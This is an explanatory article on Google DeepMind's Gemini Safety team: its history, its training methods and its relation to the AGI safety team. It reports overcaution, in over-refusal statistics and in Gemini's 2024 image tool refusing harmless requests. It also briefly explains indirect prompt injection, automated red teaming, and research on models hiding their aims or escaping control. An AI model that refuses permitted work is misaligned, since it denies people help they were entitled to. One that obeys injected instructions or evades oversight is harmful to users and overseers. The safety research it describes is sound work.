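# The Gemini Safety team at Google DeepMind: its origins, its work and its place in the company

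## How the team formed and where it sits in Google

Gemini Safety is the team at Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, that trains the company's current Gemini models to behave safely. Gemini is the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot of the same name and AI features in many of its other products. Each Gemini model has at its core a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write. Gemini Safety works mainly on post-training, the further training that shapes how a language model responds to users once it can predict text. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Much of DeepMind's safety research has concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, rather than any product in use.

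In a job advertisement, Google DeepMind calls the team "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior" of its latest Gemini models. In another, it says the team's technology is used in the Gemini app, the cloud interface through which outside developers use the models, and Search. The public record on the team is thin, consisting mostly of recruitment notices like these, a post by staff of a neighboring team, and executives' memos about much larger changes, so parts of the team's history must be inferred.

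### Safety staff before the merger

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its founders were interested in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the start, when very few people worked on the subject, and the company has had an AGI safety team since 2016. By 2022 that effort had two branches. One of them, the Alignment team, studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects at once, and each needed an explanation of how it would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

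The Scalable Alignment team worked on improving human supervision of models. People judge a model's answers during training, but they can miss subtle factual errors, biases, and flaws in reasoning that is too long to check. The team wanted models to criticize their own answers and each other's to help human judges catch these problems. It ran fewer and larger projects than the Alignment team, mostly on DeepMind's biggest language models, and worked closely with the people who trained those models.

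DeepMind had safety researchers working close to large language models before Gemini existed, but it had much less experience of releasing such models to the public. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, reported for Bloomberg that people inside the company typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct application in Google products. A safety researcher there could spend years studying a model's failures without being responsible for how that model behaved in everyday use.

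DeepMind had separate teams for technical safety and for the social effects of AI. *We want AI to benefit the world*, an older page from its website, describes the technical safety teams as working on specification (stating what a system should do), robustness (keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and assurance (checking that it behaves). It describes Ethics & Society separately, as a team of ethicists and policy researchers who studied the wider effects of AI. Google also had responsible AI groups outside DeepMind, in Google Research, the company's general computer science research division.

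### What the merger combined

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team, the part of Google Research best known for work on neural networks. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced the change with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. DeepMind had built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google Research had produced the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had run Google's AI research until then, became chief scientist and would no longer oversee large teams, according to the people who spoke to Alba and Love. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Dean's first project in the new role would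 be a series of powerful models able to handle several kinds of data, which became Gemini.

The responsible AI groups stayed in Google Research instead of joining the new unit, although the announcement used the word "responsible" repeatedly. Google Research from then on reported to James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society. So for the next year, the people building Google's most important model and many of the people whose job was responsible AI worked under different executives. When the unit was announced, workers had already told Bloomberg that Google was making compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

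A lab in this position has reason to want safety staff right beside the model, partly because of how Google uses Gemini. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) compares Google's policy on severe AI risks with those of its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI. It notes that Google has many different deployments of its strongest language models, while the other companies' policies cover a single chatbot and developer interface. A fault that remains in the model can turn up in all of Google's deployments. Each product team can add filters, but a filter can only block or pass an answer the model has already written. Teaching the model to write a better answer requires access to its training, and after April 2023 Google DeepMind held that access.

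This explanation is a reconstruction. Google does not appear to have given any reason for creating Gemini Safety, though Pichai used a similar argument a year later when he moved other safety staff.

### When Gemini Safety began

Google does not appear to have announced the team's founding either. The team cannot have had its present name before 2023, when Google first called its new models Gemini. It existed by August 2024, when Rohin Shah, Sebastian Farquhar and Anca Dragan, all of Google DeepMind, listed it among the company's safety teams without saying when it started.

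Two events inside that range could have produced it. In February 2024 Google DeepMind announced a new AI Safety and Alignment organization led by Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. CXOToday, a trade publication, described it as a combination of existing AI safety divisions and "special cohorts" of researchers and engineers who worked on generative AI. These two groups may correspond to the teams that staff described six months later, with the older safety divisions as the AGI researchers and the generative AI specialists as the beginnings of Gemini Safety. The fit is good, but nobody at Google has confirmed it. CXOToday harshly criticized the announcement as an attempt to calm policymakers worried about disinformation, though it offered no inside evidence about motives. It also complained, reasonably, that Google had not explained how the organization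 would work or what new roles it would add. That lack of explanation is one reason the origins of Gemini Safety are hard to trace.

The other event came in April 2024, when Pichai, the chief executive, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that all teams building models in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind. This would put the computing-heavy work in one place and give product divisions a single point of access to the models. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, a central department where it was putting more money into testing. Pichai expected the changes to clarify accountability and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users.

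He did not say which team inside Google DeepMind would receive the newcomers. Some may have joined Gemini Safety, which is responsible for fairness as well as safety. Fairness is a traditional concern of responsible AI groups and was never central to AGI safety, so the team would suit people from those groups, but this is at most weak evidence that any of them joined it.

The work probably began before the team had its name. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, two months before it announced Dragan's organization. A company under this much scrutiny is unlikely to have released a public chatbot model without safety training, so somebody at Google was presumably doing that work in 2023. It is not known whether those people already formed a team, who led them, or whether they called themselves Gemini Safety.

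### Dragan's organization in 2024

A post by Shah and colleagues describes the structure of the AI Safety and Alignment organization as of August 2024. Dragan led the organization, which included Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment. Gemini Safety was responsible for safety training for the then-current Gemini models. Voices of All in Alignment worked on alignment techniques for pluralism, or how a model should deal with users who hold different values and viewpoints.

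The AGI Safety and Alignment team (ASAT) was the third part and the post's main subject. It had grown out of the old Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams and was Google DeepMind's main team for technical work on existential risk from AI. Its Frontier Safety branch tested models for dangerous abilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for detecting and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

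Much more is public about ASAT than about Gemini Safety. Shah and colleagues named ASAT's leaders as Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. They reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Their post gave Gemini Safety half a sentence, with no leader, headcount or list of publications. That is to be expected, since ASAT's own people wrote the post to tell other researchers about their work, and it doesn't show which team was larger or had more influence. But it does mean that the best description of the organization comes from ASAT rather than from Gemini Safety.

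People who studied the social effects of AI seem to have worked separately from Gemini Safety already in 2024, even though some of them had just moved into the same company unit. This distinction became important in 2026. In the post, Shah and colleagues wrote of collaborating with "our Ethics and Responsibility teams" elsewhere in Google, and they did not list those teams as parts of Dragan's organization.

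### Where the team stood in 2026

Job advertisements show that Gemini Safety still existed under the same name two years later. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) advertised for a senior staff research scientist in Gemini Safety to rethink safety post-training for agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps. The scientist would work closely with the AGI safety team and the Gemini post-training organization. Gemini Safety therefore appears to have been separate from the larger group that handles Gemini's post-training in general.

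Gemini safety and AGI safety research also shared some management. By March 2026, Google DeepMind had advertised for a *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* to coordinate both the safety of Gemini models and a portfolio of AGI safety research, from within a program management team called Post-Training & Alignment. Program managers organize schedules, infrastructure and projects, but they do not necessarily have authority over the researchers. The advertisement is therefore evidence that the two kinds of safety work were coordinated, but it does not show who reported to whom.

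On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years and was its chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He oversees the development of Gemini models, research on frontier AI, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Dean left to start a company.

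Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, presented the change as a way for Hassabis to focus on the large questions around AGI while Google DeepMind moved faster on its models. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), in *Fortune*, reported that the restructuring followed delays to models and a string of prominent departures. Five days later, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) added staff exhaustion to these problems. The accounts are compatible, and both the announcement and the reporting describe a laboratory under pressure to deliver models sooner.

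The August announcement may have changed little for Gemini Safety in practice. Hassabis told employees that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been in charge of Gemini "for a while", which suggests that the announcement partly formalized an existing arrangement. If the team remained in Google DeepMind, it now ultimately reports to Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu would therefore be responsible, as Hassabis was before him, both for releasing Gemini on time and for the people who may find reasons to delay it.

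Dragan's position after August is less certain. *Anca Dragan*, a profile on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, still listed her as Director, AI Safety and Alignment, at Google DeepMind in July 2026. Such profiles often go out of date, and this one predates the change in leadership. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned her or her organization in their August messages.

### The transfer of the AI responsibility team

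Later that month, news came that Google was about to move its AI responsibility team, a group of roughly 90 people, out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) placed the move within a wider reorganization in early September. Although the headline calls it an "AI safety team", it was separate from Gemini Safety, which trains the models. The AI responsibility team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

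The news of the transfer came from Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal*. She had seen the internal email announcing it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Other accounts largely repeat hers, so they add little independent confirmation.

Members of the team objected that the move would compromise the independence of their research and make it harder to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, feared that this would limit their ability to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. Google denied that its safety programs would suffer. It said that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that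 bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of models and products.

Google's reply mostly did not address the objection about access. In 2024 Pichai had moved responsible AI staff into Google DeepMind so that they would be close to the models, but in 2026 the company justified moving the team out by saying it would be closer to other responsibility staff. Either kind of closeness can be useful. Someone who tests a finished model can do a good deal from another division if the developers keep sharing what they know, but the staff doubted that they would. According to an anonymous summary, Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, the team keeps its access to DeepMind's computing resources, which would help it run tests but not learn what the Gemini teams were planning.

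According to the same Daily News summary, which is the most specific account of who stayed behind, safety teams concerned with model behavior, privacy and security were to remain in Google DeepMind. "Model behavior" is a fair description of what Gemini Safety works on, but the summary does not name the team, and it is weak evidence because it is an unsigned digest of other people's reporting. The team's work is a better reason to think it stayed. Its researchers take part in training Gemini to change how it answers, which would be hard to do from a public policy department.

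## What safety training of a current Gemini model involves

The fullest public description of the team's everyday work is a March 2026 Google DeepMind job advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*. The person hired would post-train Gemini models that take in text, images, video or audio and answer in text, as well as models that act as agents. They would also make the models harder to abuse, especially where abuse could do serious damage, and design tests to find where the models' behavior falls short.

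The advertisement asks for models that are "safe, maximally helpful, and work for everyone", and these aims can conflict. A model that refused every request would never help a criminal, but it would be useless. Working for everyone is also hard in itself. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* acknowledges that it is difficult to suit users with very different needs, particularly on divisive political topics.

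The advertisement lists two training methods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, but does not explain how the team uses them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes the general method, and *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes parts of Google's version. The formulas in this section are for the general method, and Google's may differ in detail.

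### From a written policy to example answers

Safety training needs a written policy, because the people and programs that judge answers must use the same definition of a bad one. Google's policy for Gemini prohibits the sexual exploitation of children, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The Gemini Team also set rules about helpfulness. The model should refuse only if it cannot meet the user's goal within the policy, and a refusal should be respectful and make no assumptions about the user's motives.

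Developers then collect prompts that are likely to make the model break these rules. At Google, some come from people talking to the model and others from AI models that probe it for weaknesses. Each prompt needs a good answer for the model to learn from, and that answer is often not a refusal. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix should get a clear warning, since most people who ask want to avoid an accident.

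To produce better answers, the Gemini Team combined human editing with automated recipes loosely based on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. The team corrected both answers that broke the policy and refusals where an acceptable, helpful answer existed.

In SFT, the model learns to imitate these example answers. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training makes the tokens of the example answer more probable. For one example, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

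L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here L is the loss, x is the prompt, and y₁ to yₙ are the n tokens of the example answer in order. Each p is the probability that the model gives a token based on the prompt and the tokens before it, which are written to the right of the vertical bar. "Log" is the natural logarithm. A token that the model gives a 10% probability adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one at 90% adds about 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the average loss over many examples is low.

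Training by imitation uses examples of good answers but not the model's own bad ones, so it provides no direct information about which of the model's habits to remove or how serious each fault is.

### Rewarding better answers

Reinforcement learning fills this gap by letting the model write its own answers and scoring them. People cannot score millions of answers, so developers usually train a reward model to predict human judgments. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, and its training assumes that

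P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

In this formula, a and b are the two answers, x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, d is the difference between the scores, P is the probability that a person prefers a, and e is the constant of about 2.718. If the two scores are equal, P is 50%. If a scores two points higher than b, P is about 88%. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the choices people made.

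The language model then practices. It writes answers, receives scores, and changes its weights to maximize

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))]

J is the objective, x is a prompt from the training set, and y is the model's answer. E means the average over many such prompts and answers, so the first term is the expected reward. In the second term, p(y | x) is the probability that the current model would write that answer, and p₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, which is usually the one that SFT produced. The average of this logarithm, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The developers choose β (beta), a positive number that sets how heavily this divergence counts against the reward.

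The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and is most reliable on answers like those that people compared. Without a penalty, the language model could learn to produce strange answers that score very well but that no person would like. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, ideal training multiplies its odds against the other by e^(1/β). That factor is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets the reward change the model much more, so mistakes in the reward do more harm.

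The Gemini Team took the reward from both a reward model trained on human comparisons and a "critic", a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. Developers can rewrite the rubric without collecting new human comparisons, which should help when a policy changes or a new problem appears. The reward also has to penalize unhelpfulness, or the model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

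### Automated red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and automated red teaming uses AI models as the attackers. In the Gemini Team's version, attacking models send prompts to Gemini and other models score its answers. The attacking models use those scores to improve their next attempts, and can look for unhelpful answers as well as harmful ones. Developers can turn the failures into training examples or tests for the next version.

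This is much faster than relying on people alone, but it depends on the judges. If a judge has no rule for a certain kind of bad answer, the attackers gain nothing by finding such an answer.

In *Responsibility & Safety*, Google says the technique significantly improved resistance to indirect prompt injection, but gives no figure. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email, to try to make the agent follow them. Some of this work belongs to Google DeepMind's Security & Privacy Research Team rather than Gemini Safety. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), which introduced a technical paper on these attacks, came from that team.

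### The price of refusing too much

Over-refusal, a model's refusal to answer a harmless request, can be a much bigger problem than the percentages suggest. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. New safety training cuts the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer from 5% to 1%, so the number of harmful answers falls by 400, from 500 to 100.

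The same training raises over-refusal from 2% to 4%. Across the 990,000 harmless prompts, wrongful refusals rise from 19,800 to 39,600. That is about 50 extra wrongful refusals for every harmful answer the training prevents.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. Making fifty people look elsewhere for an answer is justified if it prevents help with a serious attack, but not if it only prevents a rude joke. Because harmless prompts are so much more common, small changes in the over-refusal rate matter. In this example, a rise of 0.04 percentage points would add 400 wrongful refusals.

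The Gemini Team found that Gemini 2.0 was substantially safer than Gemini 1.5 but refused a wide variety of harmless requests, so the team made reducing those refusals a focus of Gemini 2.5.

### The image generation failure of February 2024

Over-refusal was half of Google's most public failure of this kind. In February 2024 users of the Gemini app found that it drew historical groups, such as German soldiers of the Second World War, as people of implausibly varied races. It also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.*

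Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as someone walking a dog, but the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

Both faults came from attempts to make the feature behave well, and neither would count as unsafe if safety meant only the absence of prohibited content. A historically absurd picture of a soldier need not contain any violence or hatred. A test for over-refusal would catch the excess caution but not the absurd soldiers, because the model did produce those pictures. To catch that error, testers would have to check whether each picture suited the request, using some prompts where variety in the people shown would be welcome and others where it would be a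 mistake. It is harder to train a model to follow a fairness rule than a flat prohibition, because whether the rule is right depends on the prompt.

Raghavan did not say which team did the tuning, and there is no public evidence that Gemini Safety was responsible for it. The feature used Imagen 2, a separate image model, while the team's 2026 advertisement covers models that answer in text or act as agents.

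### Safety results and tests before launch

Google DeepMind publishes some of its safety results in model cards, short documents that accompany each model. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for a model released in August, compares that model with its predecessor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on five automated tests and gives the changes in percentage points.

| Test | What it measures | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
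| Text to text safety | Violations of the safety policies in answers to text | +1.17 | Worse |
| Multilingual safety | Violations of the safety policies across several languages | −0.48 | Better |
| Image to text safety | Violations of the safety policies in answers to images | None | Unchanged |
| Tone | How objective the model's tone is when it refuses | −0.47 | Worse |
| Unjustified refusals | Ability to answer borderline prompts while remaining safe | +0.84 | Worse |

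Google DeepMind concluded that the two models performed similarly and that unjustified refusals were low. The changes are small, but three of the five were for the worse. The new model did slightly worse on both text safety and unjustified refusals, so it did not gain safety by refusing more. Reviewers who read the flagged answers found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious.

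The card gives only changes, not the underlying rates, so a reader cannot tell whether unjustified refusals rose from 1% or from 20%. The 0.84 points also cannot be used in a calculation like the one above, because the test uses borderline prompts and most real prompts are far from borderline. Google also changes its tests between cards, so the results cannot be added up to track progress over several models. Newer models have followed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced another in November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

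Specialists from outside the development team also attacked Gemini 3.7 Flash by hand and passed their main findings back to the developers. They found its content safety similar to or better than its predecessor's, which fits the reviewers' view that many of the losses in automated tests were false alarms. The model also met the child safety thresholds that Google requires for launch. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers an image model from 2025, describes a further step in which the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews a model before launch.

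In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah, the head of ASAT, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that Google tests for present-day harms before every launch, such as whether the model will help write suicide notes or incite violence. If the results are bad enough, Google does not launch the model. Shah is generally skeptical of the emphasis on testing before launch, but he makes an exception for these harms. A model's abilities tend to grow smoothly from one version to the next, but its tendency to do bad things can change sharply after a small change in post-training, so a good result for the last version is poor evidence about the new one.

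The card also reports tests for severe risks under the Frontier Safety Framework. These tests mostly measure what a model can do rather than how it normally behaves. Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed below every capability level the framework tracks, but it reached the early-warning alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Why some fixes stay outside the model

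When a fault appears after launch, Google usually responds with filters outside the model rather than retraining it immediately. Shah told Wiblin that Gemini's single set of weights must satisfy perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, working in many languages and running quickly. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage some of the others. Engineers can aim filters at particular prompts or problems and update them much more easily than the model, though Shah added that filters cannot solve everything.

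Filters leave the model's own behavior unchanged, as Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* notes, so any harmful answer that gets past them reaches the user. Like an overcautious model, a filter that is too sensitive also withholds harmless answers.

Google uses several layers for this reason. According to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, the model and fixed filters provide general protection for businesses that build on Gemini. Those businesses can add instructions about topics to avoid, choose how strictly other filters block common kinds of harm, and use a second Gemini model to check difficult cases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also distinguishes model training from safeguards that operate while the model runs, and from monitoring and action against accounts after launch.

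Filters and refusals work best in conversations with one question and one answer. In its June 2026 advertisement for a senior scientist, Google DeepMind wrote that such methods "are not enough for agents that plan, act, and adapt over extended horizons." An agent may take hundreds of steps that look harmless individually and do damage only in combination. The job includes developing ways to measure whether safety training works in real use as well as on tests.

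## How Gemini Safety differed from the AGI safety team

In August 2024 Gemini Safety worked on models that people were already using, while the existential risks that concerned the AGI Safety and Alignment team (ASAT) would come mostly from more capable models. The comments on the post by Shah and colleagues are better evidence of how the two teams differed than the post itself. In them, a reader asked why ASAT did not do more applied work, and two staff members answered.

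A user called 4gate asked the question, according to the forum page *All of 4gate's Comments + Replies*. Arthur Conmy, an ASAT researcher who studied what happens inside language models, wrote the shorter answer, which appears on *All of Arthur Conmy's Comments + Replies*. The longer answer is probably Shah's, since its author spoke for ASAT about its priorities and defended a line of research that Shah was discussing with other readers in the same thread.

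### Harms, deadlines and publications

The near-term aims of the teams working on Gemini included preventing bad medical advice, keeping children safe and not amplifying bias, according to TechCrunch's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024). The AGI safety team was concerned with catastrophes that could come from people misusing a very capable model or from misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend.

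Gemini Safety presumably had to work to the schedule of model releases, while ASAT could study problems that no current model had. ASAT was still planning for the fairly near future. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that AGI could arrive within the coming years. In the December 2025 interview with Wiblin, reposted on a forum as *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah said that ASAT often looked between three months and five years ahead. Its horizon may have been longer in 2024.

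Gemini Safety mainly produced changes in how Gemini behaved, while ASAT mostly produced research papers, tests and tools. This largely explains why outsiders know so much more about ASAT. In the longer answer to 4gate, the author wrote that Gemini Safety did a lot of automated red teaming but that Google DeepMind usually did not publish such work. Most of the effort went into making existing research techniques work in practice, which seldom produces enough new material for a paper. Google does publish some of this work in other forms, such as its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), which covers red teaming, safety tuning and filters for the company as a whole rather than team by team.

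Another reader asked how large ASAT was. A Google DeepMind employee who had worked out the growth figures in the post, again probably Shah, replied that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. At the post's growth rates, the team would have had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. The estimate of 30 to 50 left out people working on present-day safety or adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to deliberate attacks), so Gemini Safety's staff would be additional, but nobody gave a number for them.

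### What ASAT was working on

ASAT had made three "big bets" over the previous 18 months: amplified oversight, interpretability and frontier safety.

The goal of amplified oversight is to supervise an AI system as well as if the supervisors fully understood why it gave each answer, even when it is far more capable than they are. ASAT's main approach was debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists think many of these problems are far too hard for such a judge to solve alone.

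Because real debaters do not argue perfectly, a dishonest one can break an easy question into subquestions too hard for its honest opponent to answer. Shah and colleagues reported new rules, called doubly-efficient debate, under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation to win, even if its dishonest opponent has unlimited computation. The team still considered this too much work for the honest debater, because it grew with the length of an argument written out for a human judge.

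The experiments, which used existing language models as debaters and judges without training them for debate, had disappointing results. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, a debate helped the judge significantly less than seeing the information itself, though theory suggested it should help about as much. When everyone had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The researchers also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, which debate would need in the long run. The team thought the arguments were good and the models were bad at judging them, so it planned to train better judges.

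Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. ASAT concentrated on sparse autoencoders, programs that translate the long lists of numbers inside a language model into a small number of features that a person might recognize. Training penalizes an autoencoder for inaccuracy and, in the usual design, also for the size of its feature values, so that it uses few features at a time. The second penalty can distort the result. Conmy gave a toy example in which a program has to reproduce the number 2 and pays a penalty of

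(g − 2)² + |g|

where g is its guess. The correct guess of 2 costs 2, but a guess of 1.5 costs only 1.75, so training would teach the program to guess too low. ASAT developed two designs that gave a better balance between accuracy and using few features, and a blinded study found their features no harder to interpret. It also released a large set of autoencoders for two of Google's small open models, so that researchers elsewhere could use them.

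Frontier safety was the work closest to company policy. The Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if Google added no protections. Google runs early-warning tests meant to detect a model before it reaches such a level, and is supposed to draw up a response when a model passes them. ASAT ran its dangerous capability tests on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the open model Gemma 2, and considered the Gemini 1.5 results sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. Albergotti (2024) observed in *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations* that missteps at OpenAI may have given its rivals an opening to advertise their own safety work.

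*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* criticizes the framework for not committing Google to any particular response, but accepts that it was a step in the right direction. Shah and colleagues agreed that it contained no commitments, but argued that the science was too young for them and that what mattered was whether Google did the work. A reader replied that a promise to make a plan later is hardly a safety strategy. The tests on Gemini 1.5 support the staff's point that the work was real. They do not resolve the reader's objection, because a commitment matters most when a test goes badly and acting on the result would be expensive, and that had not happened with Gemini 1.5.

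A small team led the work, but the framework applied to all of Google from the beginning. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes it as a set of protocols that the company continues to update, and by August 2026 the model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash included results from the framework's tests.

### The argument for separate teams

4gate divided safety research into pure science, evaluations, theory, and "safety practice", meaning work such as red teaming and safety training that fixes problems in real systems. ASAT seemed to do the first three, but 4gate thought its "bread and butter" should be evaluations and practice. A laboratory like Google DeepMind can see inside its own models and the systems around them, and has enough computing power to test whether a technique that works on a small model also works on a large one. Outsiders often have none of these advantages. Google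 DeepMind's models also have so many users that a single weakness can affect many people.

The author of the longer answer disagreed. The argument has four premises, one of which the author only implied:

1. Most of the work needed to make current models safe has little to do with the usual problems of AGI safety, especially misalignment.
2. If ASAT did only that work, its research on those problems would slow down by about a factor of ten.
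3. Research on those problems has to make progress before very capable models arrive.
4. Other teams at Google DeepMind, including Gemini Safety, already do the practical work.

If these premises are all true, ASAT should leave most of the practical work to others. The author only implies the premise that early progress is needed. The author did not want practical work to be ASAT's main activity "at least while models are still not that capable", so the conclusion was not meant to be permanent.

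The factor of ten was a guess. It would be about right if a tenth of the effort spent on current models also helped with misalignment, because a year's worth of AGI safety research would then take ten years. If half the effort helped, the research would take only twice as long, and the benefits of working on a real product might well justify the delay. The case for separation therefore depends heavily on how much the two kinds of work overlap. The overlap was probably small in 2024, since deciding how Gemini should answer medical questions, or correcting its refusals of harmless requests, would rarely help anyone detect a model that was hiding its aims.

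The author did want ASAT to do some practical work, because it gives researchers quick feedback and can reveal problems nobody had thought of. ASAT would also have to put its own research into practice eventually, so its members needed some practical experience.

Google DeepMind's special access is a good reason for the company to do safety practice, but not for ASAT in particular to do it, because Gemini Safety also had that access. 4gate had asked whether any such work was happening, which suggests that Google DeepMind's publishing habits had made it hard for an interested outsider to see.

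4gate's complaint about slow feedback is harder to dismiss. Researchers had proposed debate six years earlier and discussed it since, but when someone finally tried it, it did not work as expected. The staff member still basically believed the theory and thought the experiments showed what needed fixing. They argued that only improving what already works would mean ignoring strong theoretical reasons to continue with debate. They also said that 4gate's categories had no obvious place for experiments on future problems, such as the debate experiments. These provide feedback without turning ASAT into a product team. That is a reasonable answer, but such experiments are useful only to the extent that they resemble the future problem. A weak language model judging a stronger one may not fail in the same ways as a person judging a system far beyond human ability.

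Dragan, who was responsible for both teams, put more emphasis on what they had in common. She told TechCrunch in February 2024 that dealing with present-day concerns and dealing with catastrophic risks "are not mutually exclusive". She said the technical remedies often overlap, and work on either problem can help with the other.

One of her examples was how hard it is to be confident that a model won't misbehave in rare cases that tests miss. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one in every million prompts. A test with 100,000 independent prompts would miss the fault about 90% of the time, but the model would give about 1,000 disastrous answers in a billion. Better ways to find rare faults would help whether the disastrous answer was bad medical advice or an attempt to escape human control.

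Dragan's view is compatible with the argument for separate teams, because she was talking about techniques and the staff member was talking about how people spend their time. Two teams can use the same techniques and still spend most of their time on different problems. Her view suggests that the teams should stay in close contact, and is a good reason to put both under one director.

### Work that could belong to either team

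Conmy wrote that there were no "sharp and fast lines" between Gemini Safety and ASAT. Most Gemini Safety projects, and several ASAT projects, aimed to develop safety practices that people could test immediately.

The example under discussion was activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of retraining it. In a simple version, researchers record the activations that two contrasting words produce, such as "Love" and "Hate". They then add the difference to the model's activations as it processes another prompt:

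h′ = h + c(a₁ − a₂)

Here h is the original activations at some point in the model, h′ is the altered activations, a₁ and a₂ are the activations for the two words, and c sets the strength of the change. In 2024 the technique was part of ASAT's work, because Alex Turner, who invented it with collaborators, was working on it there.

The uses of steering fell less clearly within ASAT's remit. Turner and his collaborators had tested it on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is a fault of ordinary chatbots. When Conmy asked whether steering added anything to fine-tuning, Turner replied that each method had completely removed the sycophancy in their test, so they would need a harder test to find out. If steering had proved better than safety training at fixing such faults, Gemini Safety would have had an obvious use for it. Conmy himself later moved toward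 work on current models. By June 2026, his website described his job as post-training to better align Gemini, but did not name his team.

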